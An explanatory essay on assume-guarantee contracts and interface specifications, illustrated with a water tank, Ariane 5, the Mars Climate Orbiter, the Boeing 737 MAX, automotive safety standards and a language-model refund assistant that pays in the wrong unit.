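# Assume-guarantee contracts and interface specifications as protection against component interaction failures

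## Components, interfaces and the idea of a contract

An assume-guarantee contract specifies one component of a larger system in two clauses. The assumption states the conditions that the component's surroundings must meet, and the guarantee states what the component will do as long as those conditions hold. Engineers write such contracts so that separate teams or companies can build the pieces of an aircraft, a car or a program independently and find out before assembly whether the pieces will work together. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024), a control engineering paper, compares these contracts to component datasheets. A chip's datasheet gives the voltages and temperatures within which the chip works, and the performance a buyer can count on inside those limits.

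Software that relies on AI language models is also built from separate components, some of which behave less predictably than a chip. How much of the method applies to them is an open question.

### Components that pass their tests and fail together

A component is a part of a system that people can build, test and replace separately, such as a sensor, a program or a language model. Its environment is everything outside it that it interacts with, including other components and the system's users. An interface specification is a written description of the formats, units, ranges and timing of what passes between components, and the order in which messages may come.

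Suppose a water tank has a level sensor and a controller that shuts the inlet valve. One firm builds the sensor to a specification that requires a reading every ten seconds, accurate to a millimetre. Another firm builds the controller, which must shut the valve within one second of any reading above a mark 10 centimetres below the rim. The sensor passes when the first firm checks it against a ruler. The controller passes when the second firm checks it with a signal generator that happens to supply ten readings a second. In the finished tank, the water rises 2 centimetres a second, so it reaches the rim five seconds after crossing the mark. If it crosses just after a reading, the next reading comes ten seconds later and the valve may take another second to close, by which time the tank has been overflowing for six seconds.

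Neither component broke, and repeating either firm's tests would reveal no fault. This is an interaction failure, a system failure that arises from how components work together even though each met its own specification. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes such losses as growing in number and importance, largely because of computer control. Software contributes to a loss by doing exactly what its developers intended in a system where that behavior is unsafe, rather than by wearing out as a valve does. Leveson traces most such losses to errors in the requirements, including incomplete or wrong assumptions about how the controlled system operates.

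In the tank, the wrong assumption was about how often readings arrive, and nobody had written it down. The software engineer David Parnas made a general point about such assumptions in 1971. According to a later summary of his paper, *Information distribution aspects of design methodology* (2016), the connections between a program's modules are the assumptions that the modules make about each other, and describing them only as passed parameters, shared data and transfers of control is a dangerous oversimplification. A team can therefore safely change a module only in ways that keep the other modules' assumptions about it true.

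That is hard to do when the assumptions are unknown. A developer of the data-storage software Hadoop gave an example in a comment under the same summary. The general Java documentation did not require output streams to support simultaneous writes from several parts of a program. Hadoop's stream happened to support them, and the database HBase came to depend on this. When Hadoop's developers added an encrypted stream that handled simultaneous writes differently, HBase broke.

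### The contract as a pair

A contract for the tank's controller could have two assumptions: a reading arrives at least every two seconds, and the water rises no faster than 2 centimetres a second. Its guarantee would be that the valve closes before the water has risen 10 centimetres above the mark. The guarantee holds under these assumptions because, in the worst case, the valve closes after three seconds, when the water has risen 6 centimetres. The sensor's specification gives ten seconds between readings, so anyone who compares it with this contract can see the mismatch before any pipe is installed.

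Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, put the idea into mathematics. They start from runs, where a run is a complete history of the values that a component's variables and connections take over time. A contract is a pair (A, G) in which A is the set of runs that meet the assumption and G the set of runs that meet the guarantee. If M is the set of runs that an actual component allows, the component satisfies the contract when

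M ∩ A ⊆ G.

In words, the guarantee holds in every run of the component in which the assumption A holds. Runs in which A fails do not violate the contract. *Compositional Cyber-Physical Systems Theory* (2021) illustrates this with a contract that assumes the environment never supplies the input y = 0, which leaves the component's behavior on zero undefined. A component that divides by y needs such an assumption.

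Under this definition, if A is empty, so that no environment could ever meet the assumption, every component satisfies the contract, even one that does nothing. It is easy to write a less extreme version of such a contract by accident. A supplier who adds many assumptions makes the guarantee easier to keep but less useful to everyone else.

It therefore matters whether the assumption is a requirement on the environment. Some theories treat a contract as a bare implication, in which the guarantee holds if the assumption does. Cimatti and Tonetta (2014), in *Contracts-refinement proof system for component-based embedded systems*, treat it as two separate requirements, one on the component and one on its environment. An environment satisfies the contract only if all of its runs lie within A, and a design that puts a component into any other environment is incorrect, however good the component.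 Only the second reading helps against interaction failures. Under the bare implication, the tank controller would satisfy its contract, and the violated assumption would not count as an error.

Cimatti and Tonetta use the example of an aircraft wheel-braking system with two redundant inputs for the brake pedal's position. The system guarantees a delay of at most 10 time units between the brake signal and its execution. It assumes that the two inputs always carry the same value and that the system never has more than one fault. The first assumption is a requirement on whatever supplies the inputs. The second limits the safety claim, because the contract no longer covers the delay after two faults. These definitions are the basis for an algebra of contracts, with rules for substituting one contract for another and for deriving the contract of a combined system.

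### From preconditions to whole systems

The two-part form comes from attempts to prove programs correct. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969), which builds on work by Robert Floyd, introduced the notation P{Q}R, which means that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when it finishes. P is the precondition, and R was later called the postcondition. One of Hoare's examples is a short program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. He proves that when it finishes, x equals the remainder plus y times the quotient, and the remainder is smaller than y.

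The proof needs no precondition, not even that y is nonzero, although the program subtracts zero forever when y is zero. Hoare points out that the notation covers only programs that finish, so a program that never finishes cannot violate a specification written in it. This gap is tolerable in a division routine but not in a brake, and later theories had to bring time into the specification.

In *Applying "Design by Contract"*, Meyer (1992) turned preconditions and postconditions into a working method for programmers and built it into the programming language Eiffel. Meyer's analogy is a contract with a Paris courier. The client hands over a parcel of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pays 100 francs. The courier delivers it within four hours and need not deal with parcels that are too big, too heavy or unpaid. Each party's obligation benefits the other. Under Meyer's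 No Hidden Clauses rule, a client who meets the listed conditions owes nothing further.

In a program, the client is the code that calls a routine, and the supplier is the routine. If the precondition is false when the routine is called, the bug is in the client. If the precondition was true but the postcondition is false when the routine returns, the bug is in the supplier. Meyer concluded that a routine should not check its precondition again in its body, which many programmers of the time would have resisted. The usual advice, known as defensive programming, was to add every check that might help. Meyer objected that redundant checks make software more complex, which creates more places for errors and so more apparent need for checks.

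Preconditions and postconditions describe a program at its start and end. That suits a routine that runs alone and returns a result. When several programs run at once and share variables, one can disturb another before it finishes, so computer scientists added "rely" conditions on the interference that a program can tolerate, and "guarantee" conditions on its own use of the shared variables. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, trace this line of work from Floyd and Hoare through Meyer to theories for computer-controlled physical systems, which multiplied in the 2000s.

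Aerospace and car companies had reason to want contracts. They had once designed most of their products in house, but from the 1980s they bought entire subsystems from suppliers, and errors came to light late, when the subsystems were put together. The 2018 monograph reproduces market research from 2008 in which 63 percent of tasks in system integration, testing and verification in the automotive sector ran late, compared with about 30 percent of tasks in system architecture and specification. The figures are old and do not show how many of the delays came from mismatched assumptions. The European research project SPEEDS, for which Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone developed their 2007 theory, aimed to let distributed teams work in parallel without discovering such errors late. Westman and Nyberg (2018) describe the result as a shift from using contracts to specify software to treating them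 as a central philosophy of systems engineering.

### What a contract adds to a data format

Most software interfaces already have some specification, usually a data format or a type. A type fixes the form of a value, such as a whole number or a date. The tank's sensor and controller could use the same type, say a whole number of millimetres, and the tank would still overflow.

A contract can also specify how outputs depend on inputs, how soon they must follow the inputs, and what must be true of the component's environment in the meantime. Benveniste and colleagues called in 2007 for a mathematical definition of how components and their combinations behave, beyond the ports and types of the interface. People most often omit the environment from these descriptions. In a 2018 monograph, Benveniste and colleagues identify incomplete descriptions of the conditions of use as a recurrent cause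 of failures that send work back and forth between companies. In their examples, the descriptions lack information about how and how often things fail, interference through shared resources, or boundary conditions.

The other addition is a rule about fault. Meyer's rule assigns fault between a caller and a routine, and the 2018 monograph extends the idea to whole supply chains, where contracts could serve as a technical counterpart to the legal agreements between companies. A two-party rule does not quite cover the tank example. The sensor's maker supplied a reading every ten seconds, as agreed, while the controller's maker supplied a controller that works with a reading every two seconds. If both had put this in writing, the fault would lie with whoever joined the two components without comparing the documents.

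### Models, tools and scaffolds

A language model, or model for short, is a program that takes in text and produces text using a very large set of numbers, which its developers obtain by training it on data. A tool is a program or service that a model can call, such as a database query or a payment function. A scaffold is the ordinary program around the model that builds its prompts, reads its replies and carries out its tool calls. The scaffold is necessary because the model only produces text, which has no effect until another program acts on it.

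Scaffolds and many tools are conventional software, so Hoare's kind of reasoning applies to them in principle. Hoare started from the premise that one can deduce from a program's text everything it will do in a given environment. He contrasted this with the common habit of trying a program on a reasonable variety of cases and then believing that it will always work. With a language model, developers can do little more than try cases, because they can inspect every number in the model but have no method for deducing from those numbers what it will output for every possible request.

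A model also typically chooses each fragment of text at random, according to probabilities it computes, so the same request can produce different replies. Developers can reduce or remove this randomness, but even then a slight rewording of the request may change the answer, and the only way to learn the answer to an untried request is to try it.

Tests only sample a model's behavior, so people can characterize it only statistically. If a model gets something wrong in one reply out of a hundred, independently each time, a run of a hundred tests will show no error about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Test results also apply only to requests that resemble the tested ones. A contract for a model can keep the form (A, G), but it needs to be a statistical contract, which attaches a probability to the guarantee, for example that at least 99 replies in 100 will have some property.

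### A refund assistant

Consider an online shop that uses a model to handle refunds. The system has four components.

| Component | Receives | Delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Instructions, the customer's message, the order record | A reply that names the order and the amount to refund |
| Order-lookup tool | An order number | The items, the date and the price paid |
| Payment tool | An order number and an amount in whole cents | A payment of that amount to the customer |
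| Scaffold | Messages, model replies, tool results | Prompts for the model, calls to the two tools |

A customer writes that the kettle from order 4471 arrived broken. The model outputs a request for the order record, and the scaffold runs the lookup tool, which returns a price of $24.00. The model's reply gives a refund amount of 24, with no unit. The scaffold takes that number from the reply and passes it to the payment tool, which reads amounts in cents, so the customer receives 24 cents.

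Every component could have passed its tests. Graders saw the model reply "24" for a 24-dollar kettle and marked it correct. The payment tool paid $24.00 when given 2400. The scaffold passed on each number unchanged, as its specification required. The payment tool's type check did not catch the mismatch, because 24 is a whole number. If the kettle had cost $24.50, the model might have written 24.5, and the tool would have rejected it. Because the check catches the mismatch only at some prices, the error could look like an occasional glitch.

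A contract for the payment tool would assume that the amount is the refund due, in whole cents, and would guarantee to pay exactly that amount once. By Meyer's rule, a call with 24 is then the caller's fault. But the caller is the scaffold, and its specification required only that it forward the number. No component was responsible for supplying the amount in cents. Once the assumption is written down, the shop's developers have to decide whether the model must write the amount in cents or the scaffold must convert it.

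With ordinary components, that decision would be enough. Meyer advises against double checks on the assumption that the caller's programmer can make the precondition true every time, which a model's developers cannot do. Suppose they instruct the model to write amounts in cents, and it does so in 97 replies out of 100 but writes dollars in the other three. If the scaffold forwards the numbers unchanged, those three customers get a hundredth of their money. If the scaffold multiplies every number by 100, those three get the right amount, but the other 97 get 100 times what they are owed, or $2,400 for the kettle.

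## Deciding which interaction failures a contract can catch

The refund assistant paid 24 cents because nobody had written down the unit of the refund amount. A contract that named the unit would have exposed that mistake, but the shop could also lose money through failures that no such clause would reveal. Engineers need to decide which kind of failure they are worried about before writing contracts, because contracts help far more with some kinds than others.

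| Kind of failure | Example in the refund assistant | What it takes to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten assumption | No document gives the unit of the refund amount | Someone writes the unit into the payment tool's contract |
| Unchecked assumption | The contract requires cents, but nobody looks at what the model writes | Someone compares the model's replies with the contract |
| False assumption | The model writes cents in every test, then dollars when real customers mention dollars | Someone tests under the conditions of real use |
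| Wrong or missing system requirement | A customer asks twice about one kettle and gets two correct payments | Someone asks what the whole system must never do |

Real accidents seldom fit neatly into one row. Three aerospace losses, all with official inquiries, come close enough to be useful.

### An unwritten limit: Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures a rocket's orientation and movement. Its software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One function aligned the unit before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, so that Ariane 4 crews could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane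 4.

The function converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value passed the limit and the conversion failed. The backup unit's computer shut down first. The active unit, which ran identical software, followed about 0.05 seconds later. It sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer then swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke apart.

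The engineers had considered the limit. They found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent, and because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of the velocity variable on Ariane 4. Partners at several contractual levels agreed to the decision, but the Board found no justification for it in the source code and called the assumption "essentially obscured" from outside review. Engineers can thus know an assumption well without writing it down for the people who reuse the component.

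A useful contract for the unit would have assumed a maximum horizontal velocity during those 40 seconds. The supplier could have worked out this limit from its own code, but could not have checked it against the Ariane 5 trajectory, because the partners had jointly agreed to leave the trajectory out of the specification. The lead contractor, which the Board calls the Industrial Architect, was responsible for that check and should have made it when the project decided to reuse the unit, and again at the review before the first flight. The Board concluded that every mission-critical device should come with a declaration of its limits, and that such a declaration would have revealed the conflict with the trajectory.

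### Would a contract have saved the rocket?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, answered "probably yes". They classified the accident as a reuse error caused by the lack of a precise specification for the reused module. In Meyer's language Eiffel, the conversion routine would have begun with a precondition that the horizontal bias variable must not exceed a stated maximum. Testers could have switched on an automatic check. Jézéquel and Meyer doubted that the check would have stayed on during the flight, given the limits on computing time, and considered the precondition most useful as documentation. They argued that any quality assurance team "worth its salt" would have checked that every call satisfied the precondition, and would immediately have found that the Ariane 5 software did not.

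In *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*, Ken Garlington (1997), who developed flight control software at Lockheed Martin, disputed every step of the documentation argument. He pointed out that someone has to write the precondition correctly, and that reviewers with the right expertise have to read the code rather than other documents, pick this condition out of a great many, and have the trajectory data to test it against. The developers thought an overflow so improbable that they might never have written the condition, and the reviewers at the supplier would have lacked the trajectory data.

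Garlington also found mistakes in the proposed precondition. It took a whole number as input, but the software failed while converting a number with a fractional part to a whole number, so the check would have come too late. It also had no lower limit, so it would have accepted a large negative value that caused the same error. Checks during testing would not have helped either, since the supplier would have tested with Ariane 4 data, which satisfied the condition. A check in flight needs a sensible response when it fails, and the unit had responded to the error it detected by shutting down, as its specification required.

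Robert Dewar, an advocate of the rival language Ada, agreed that interface requirements should be clear but found the claim about Eiffel "entirely unconvincing", since almost any extra care at this point would have prevented the crash. On the web page that carries Dewar's comments, Jézéquel later conceded that contracts were neither sufficient nor necessary. He wrote that the necessary step was to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new context.

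Garlington's argument about the word "probably" is the stronger one. A precondition inside the code would have been most visible to the supplier's programmers, who were badly placed to see that it was false. The Board, however, proposed declaring the limits of the whole unit to the people choosing it for a new rocket, and Garlington's objection does not apply to them because they had the trajectory. Under Cimatti and Tonetta's definition, a design is incorrect unless the environment meets the assumption. If those people had also followed this rule, someone would have had to compare the unit's velocity limit with the trajectory. If the trajectory had been left out, the limit would have had nothing to be compared with. An overconfident team could still have approved the unit, but it would have had to do so in writing.

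Garlington is also right that a test would have been enough to catch the fault. The Board found that ground tests with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed it, and simulations after the accident reproduced it. The project had replaced the real unit with a software model in its full-flight simulations. Testing would have worked well because the overflow happened on a normal flight with no other faults. A written limit is more useful when the dangerous condition is rare, because a reasonable set of tests may never produce it.

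### A specification that nobody checked: Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter on 23 September 1999 even though the crucial assumption was in writing. On the way to Mars, the spacecraft fired small thrusters to remove momentum that had built up in its flywheels, and each firing slightly changed its course. Ground software calculated this effect and wrote it to a file, which navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used to estimate the trajectory. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains that the interface specification required newton-seconds, but the software wrote pound-seconds. The file therefore recorded a firing of 10 pound-seconds as 10 instead of 44.5, and the navigators read it as 10 newton-seconds.

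They therefore underestimated the effect of the firings by a factor of 4.45. Their last planned course correction aimed for a first closest approach of 226 kilometres above Mars. Calculations after the loss put it at 57 kilometres, below the 80-kilometre minimum that the spacecraft could survive.

The existing specification already stated the units, so a contract could have added nothing on that point. The project lacked a check that the software followed the specification. According to NASA (2009), neither the programmers nor the testers had properly used the specification, and the investigators found no evidence of complete end-to-end testing. The developers could have checked the software before launch by running one known thruster firing through it and comparing the number in the file with a hand calculation. The navigators had a second opportunity during the flight, because the spacecraft's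 own software used the correct units and sent its velocity calculations to Earth, but they did not learn of this until long after launch.

The file did fail some checks. For the first four months of the flight the navigators could not use it, because it had several format errors and wrong data about the spacecraft's orientation. Engineers fixed those faults by April 1999. A format error tends to get attention because the receiving program has trouble reading the file, but the program can read a number in the wrong unit without difficulty. Within a week of using the corrected files, the navigators saw signs that the data understated the firings, but they pursued the problem by e-mail and never entered it in the formal system for reporting anomalies. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 came from a more mechanical mismatch, between 21 expected input values and the 20 that the software supplied.

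In this accident too, the navigation team seems to have relied on an unwritten assumption, that the orbiter resembled an earlier spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor, whose solar panels were symmetrical. The orbiter had a single panel on one side, so sunlight turned it more strongly, and its thrusters had to fire more often to relieve its flywheels. They fired 10 to 14 times as often as the team expected. Engineers had dropped a daily half-turn that would have cancelled this effect, and nobody told the navigators. A contract for the thruster data could have included an expected number of firings per week. The violation would then have been visible early in the flight, even to someone who didn't know that the units were wrong.

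### A false assumption about pilots: the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply into the airflow. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people on board died.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, and its safety assessment relied on the pilots to deal with it. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, lists Boeing's assumptions about those pilots. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognize the unintended movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the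 control column and would follow the emergency procedures they had memorized. These assumptions matched guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Boeing used them for all its models.

Boeing also tested them in a flight simulator, but the test reproduced only the movement of the stabilizer, the tail surface that MCAS controlled. In the real failure, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to find the right procedure while dealing with all these signals. According to the NTSB, neither the simulator tests nor the written assessment had examined the combined effect.

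Accounts differ on how quickly Boeing expected pilots to respond. The Indonesian inquiry, as reported in NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*, found that Boeing assumed three seconds, while pilots took about eight on both the accident flight and the same aircraft's previous flight. The US House Transportation Committee (2020) said federal guidelines assumed four seconds, and found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator. CBS News reported that this result dated from 2012 and appeared in six internal reports, but that Boeing did not tell the FAA. The term "false assumption" therefore understates the problem, since people inside the company had evidence against it.

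The four-second estimate affected how carefully Boeing had to design the rest of the system. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes it as one reason the failure was classified as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and carries lighter safety requirements.

A contract for MCAS would have had to treat the crew as part of the environment and state their response time as an assumption, together with the conditions in which it must hold. Those conditions include the stick shaker and other alerts, the possibility that MCAS could activate again five seconds after a pilot corrected it, and the range of people who fly the aircraft. The crew of the previous Lion Air flight did regain control, after several activations, by switching off the electric motor that moved the stabilizer. Because an assumption about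 response time may hold for only some crews, it needs to state the proportion of crews expected to respond in time as well as the time itself.

Boeing should have checked this assumption with ordinary airline crews before it chose the hazard category, and the FAA should have seen the measurements. Flight recorder data from the first crash provided another chance to check it, more than four months before the second crash. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts that may accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop better methods for validating assumptions about pilots.

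The designers could also have assumed less of the pilots. The Indonesian investigators, quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, criticized MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. If MCAS had compared two sensors and stayed off when they disagreed, neither crew would have had to react to it within seconds. Writing an assumption down can help designers even before anyone tests it, because they can see how much they are asking of the pilot and decide to ask for less.

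### When every contract holds

The specification for Ariane 5's reference unit required it to respond to any software error by reporting the failure, storing the details and stopping its processor. The unit met this requirement, so no comparison between the supplier's product and its specification would have found anything wrong. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board attributed the requirement to a habit in the Ariane program of considering only random hardware failures. If one computer breaks at random, it makes sense to turn it off and use the backup. But a design error affects both computers at once, so the rule switched off two units with working hardware.

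The US inquiry into the 737 MAX raised the same problem about regulation. Both Boeing and the FAA had suggested that the certification complied with the rules. The House Transportation Committee's staff answered in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that two fatal crashes of a "compliant airplane" within five months proved that the rules needed repair.

Nancy Leveson has long argued that such cases reveal a limit of any method that works component by component. Leveson regards safety as a property of the whole system, because the same behavior can be harmless in one setting and fatal in another. For example, shutting down after an error is safe if an independent backup takes over but disastrous if the backup has the same fault, and nobody can tell which will happen by studying the unit alone. Leveson instead starts from the losses people want to prevent,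 works out which actions could lead to them in which circumstances, and only then derives constraints on equipment, operators and management.

Defenders of contracts can accept nearly all of this. Their method also lets engineers start from a requirement on the whole system and divide it among the components. For the water tank, the requirement is that the water never reaches the rim. Engineers can split this into a limit of two seconds between sensor readings and a limit of one second for the controller to respond. The argument for the tank's safety holds even though neither component is "safe" by itself.

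This is a good answer to the claim that contracts cannot express safety, but it does not help with a requirement that nobody thought of. Suppose the tank supplies a building's fire sprinklers. A controller that keeps the inlet valve shut forever satisfies the division above, since the water never reaches the rim, but the sprinklers run dry. Rechecking the contracts, however rigorously, would only confirm that the tank does not overflow. Someone first has to ask what the tank is for, and Leveson's kind of analysis is designed to raise that question. Engineers can then write the resulting requirements into the suppliers' contracts.

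The division is also harder when part of the system is a person or an organization. A sensor's maker can promise a reading every two seconds, but an airline can't promise that every crew will diagnose a confusing failure in four seconds, even if a contract requires it.

### How common these failures are

No study has sorted a large sample of failures into these four kinds, but three studies give some idea of the proportions. The oldest, *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (Lutz, 1993), examined 387 software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Most of the errors that could have endangered the spacecraft came from differences between the documented requirements and what the system needed, or from misunderstandings about the software's interface with the rest of the system. Few of the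 errors were simple coding mistakes inside one module.

The timing of the tests partly explains this result. By the time engineers assemble a spacecraft, they have already tested its modules separately and removed many of the coding mistakes. Even so, Lutz's two main sources need different remedies. Contracts directly address misunderstood interfaces, but they help with inadequate requirements only if writing the contract prompts someone to notice what is missing.

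Cloud computing is a closer parallel to AI systems because it joins large programs that separate teams develop and update. In *Fail through the Cracks*, Tang and colleagues (2023) studied failures that arose from discrepancies between two interacting systems, such as a data-processing engine and the storage system beneath it. They examined public incident reports from major cloud providers and attributed about a fifth to such failures. They also analyzed 120 cases from widely used open-source systems, about half of which concerned the data that one system passed to another. Many of these look like good candidates for contracts, since two programs that interpret the same value differently are making incompatible assumptions. The 120 cases are a selection of reported interaction failures, so they cannot show how common such failures are among all software faults.

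For language models, the best-known count of failures is in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025). It covers systems in which several model-based agents divide a task, for example by having one plan a program, another write it and a third test it. Human experts read records of the agents' work and developed a list of 14 failure modes, with high agreement between annotators. The team then used a language model to apply the list to a larger collection, which grew to more than 1,600 records from seven systems. Somewhat over 40 percent of the failures concerned the system's design and instructions, such as an agent ignoring its assigned role or not knowing when to stop. About a third arose between agents, for instance when one withheld information another needed. The rest, under a quarter, were missing or inadequate checks of the result.

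The middle group does not correspond neatly to the share of failures that contracts could prevent. An agent that ignores its role has broken its own specification, if it had one, so that is a component failure, although a contract might still detect it. An agent that withholds information may have followed every instruction it received. For most of these agents, the only specification was a few paragraphs of prompt text, so there is no firm way to decide whether a component or the interaction failed. The systems also ran on models that newer ones have since overtaken. Better models probably make some of the 14 modes rarer, but they cannot supply a requirement that the developers never wrote.

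## Writing assumptions and guarantees for aircraft and cars

Car and aircraft engineers first state what the whole vehicle must do or must never do, then divide that requirement among the components. For each component, they write down what it needs and what it delivers, and they trace every need to someone who has to meet it. For example, an electronic steering lock pushes a bolt into the steering column when the driver parks. The requirement for the whole car is that the bolt must never go in while the car is moving.

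ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry association, analyzes such a steering lock under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Another computer sends the car's speed over the in-vehicle network. One part of the lock's software processes the speed, a second decides whether to lock, and a third switches the lock. For each part, the engineers ask what happens if its output is wrong. If the speed software reports movement while the car is standing still, the steering merely stays unlocked. If it reports zero while the car is moving, the driver may lose the steering. ZVEI therefore requires the speed software to pass on a zero only if the message's sequence number and checksum are correct, a check that can reveal lost or corrupted messages.

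A wrong speed with a valid checksum would still pass. The analysis therefore also requires the engineers responsible for the whole car to ensure that the speed signal meets ASIL D, the strictest of the standard's four safety levels. The lock's developers cannot ensure this themselves. Until the carmaker passes the requirement to the supplier of the speed computer, nobody has agreed to meet it, even though the lock's safety depends on it.

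### Functional, timing and safety contracts

A component usually needs several contracts. A functional contract relates its outputs to its inputs, a timing contract limits delays, and a safety contract covers what happens when something goes wrong. For the steering lock, they could look like this:

| Contract | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A reported speed of zero means that the car is standing still | The bolt goes in only if the reported speed is zero |
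| Timing | The key is off and the car is standing still | The bolt is in place within 100 milliseconds |
| Safety | The sender numbers each speed message and adds a checksum | If a message fails the check, the speed software does not report zero |

The 100 milliseconds come from *Towards a Generic Modeling Language for Contract-Based Design*, in which Iber, Höller and colleagues modelled a similar lock and allowed 80 milliseconds for unlocking. Their lock enters a failure state if the key is off while the car is moving. The timing guarantees then do not hold until the lock has restarted and recovered, so a component that relies on quick unlocking has to allow for that state.

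The timing assumption differs from the other two. A driver who leaves the key on has not violated anything, because that condition only selects the case that the contract covers. The functional assumption, however, is a requirement that a supplier must meet. Engineers who confuse the two may look for someone to blame when no one is at fault, or miss a supplier's failure.

The lock can also miss its 100-millisecond deadline if its program has to wait for the processor. In AUTOSAR, a software architecture that carmakers and their suppliers developed jointly, programs from several suppliers can share one processor. AUTOSAR's timing extensions let engineers limit how long a chain of events may take, such as from the turn of the key to the movement of the bolt, and how old a value may be when a program uses it. Engineers can then divide the time limit for the chain among its steps. For the lock,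 they might allow 20 milliseconds for the network, 30 for the software and 50 for the motor.

The software's 30 milliseconds depend on how much processor time the other programs take. According to ZVEI, the AUTOSAR operating system can detect a task that overruns its time, and can monitor whether interrupts, which make the processor pause its current work, arrive at the expected rate. To use that monitor, someone has to write down the expected rate, which is an assumption about the other suppliers' programs.

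### Parts designed before the car exists

A chip maker often designs a part before any carmaker has chosen it. ISO 26262 permits this and calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier imagines a plausible vehicle, works out which safety requirements the part would have there, and builds the part to meet them. Its safety manual lists these assumed requirements and the assumptions of use, which are conditions the customer must fulfil. Microchip's safety document *Abbreviations and Definitions* makes the system integrator responsible for verifying and fulfilling all of these conditions.

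The carmaker or other integrator first compares the assumed requirements with the real ones for its vehicle, then confirms each assumption of use. If there is a mismatch, the integrator must add a safety measure or reject the part. ZVEI warns that customers can easily overlook this work when they consider buying such a part. Customers also have to deal with functions they do not need, like the alignment function that Ariane 5 inherited from Ariane 4. ISO 26262 allows unneeded functions if the customer can ensure that they stay inactive.

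Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, followed one part through the whole process, a program that moves a wheel loader's lifting arm to a stored position when the operator presses a button. They wrote its contracts without a particular vehicle in mind, then put the program into two loaders, a giant machine for closed construction sites and a small, faster one that often works elsewhere, for example in public service.

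One contract concerned where the arm stops. The requirement allowed an error of 0.04 radians, or about 12 centimetres at the end of a three-metre arm. The contract assumed that the angle sensor was accurate to 0.02 radians, that the arm's drive added at most 0.01, and that the stored position added no error. The program's own command was accurate to 0.01. In the worst case the errors add up:

0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.04

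This leaves no margin, so a slightly worse sensor would break the guarantee. The small loader received a better angle sensor and an error-detecting code to protect the stored position. The giant loader did not meet the assumption, but it did not need to because it worked in a controlled area on tasks that needed little precision. An inaccurate stop there affected quality rather than safety.

Other contracts applied to every vehicle. One required the program to switch itself off above a set speed, which could be at most 20 kilometres an hour. The limit was 20 for the giant loader and 10 for the small one. Šljivo and colleagues separated the two kinds of contract because a supplier who made every condition compulsory would have excluded the giant loader over precision it did not need.

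### How much to assume

A strong assumption places strict conditions on the environment. Developers can then leave out checks and corrections, which makes the component simpler, but integration becomes fragile because every vehicle has to meet those conditions and any replacement sensor may violate them. A component with a weak assumption fits more vehicles but needs more code, testing and computing time. The Ariane engineers chose strong assumptions for three variables, which they left unprotected to save computing time.

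An assumption can also be so strong that it is too expensive to meet. Another of the loader contracts assumed that the angle sensor and the stored position never deliver a wrong value. Neither loader met this assumption, and Šljivo and colleagues give cost as the reason for the small one. The contract about the stopping position remained usable because it required only that the input error be limited. A supplier whose customers keep rejecting an assumption can look for a tolerance that still supports the requirement.

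A contract's assumptions can also rule out the problem that a component should handle. The loader program had to switch off if it detected an erroneous input, such as an arm angle outside the range from 0 to 3 radians. The contract guarantees this, but it also assumes that the angle is always within that range. Because a guarantee applies only when its assumption holds, the contract guarantees nothing when the angle is out of range, although the actual program may well switch off. Removing the range from the assumption fixes the contract.

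### Faults in written assumptions

Some assumptions appear only in the prose around a contract. The loader program had a timer to detect hydraulic leaks, because a leak slows the arm. The timer had to run for between 1 and 1.2 times the arm's longest lifting time under full load, which was 10 to 12 seconds for the giant loader and about 5 to 6 for the small one, whose arm was twice as fast.

Suppose an engineer copies a 12-second timer setting into the small loader. Comparing it with the loader's lifting time shows the mistake. But if the engineer also copies the 10-second lifting time, the two numbers are consistent and the contract's formal condition holds. Formally, the lifting time only has to be greater than zero. The requirement that it be the actual arm's lifting time appears only in the accompanying description. Engineers can find such gaps by asking which measurement could prove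 each number in a contract wrong.

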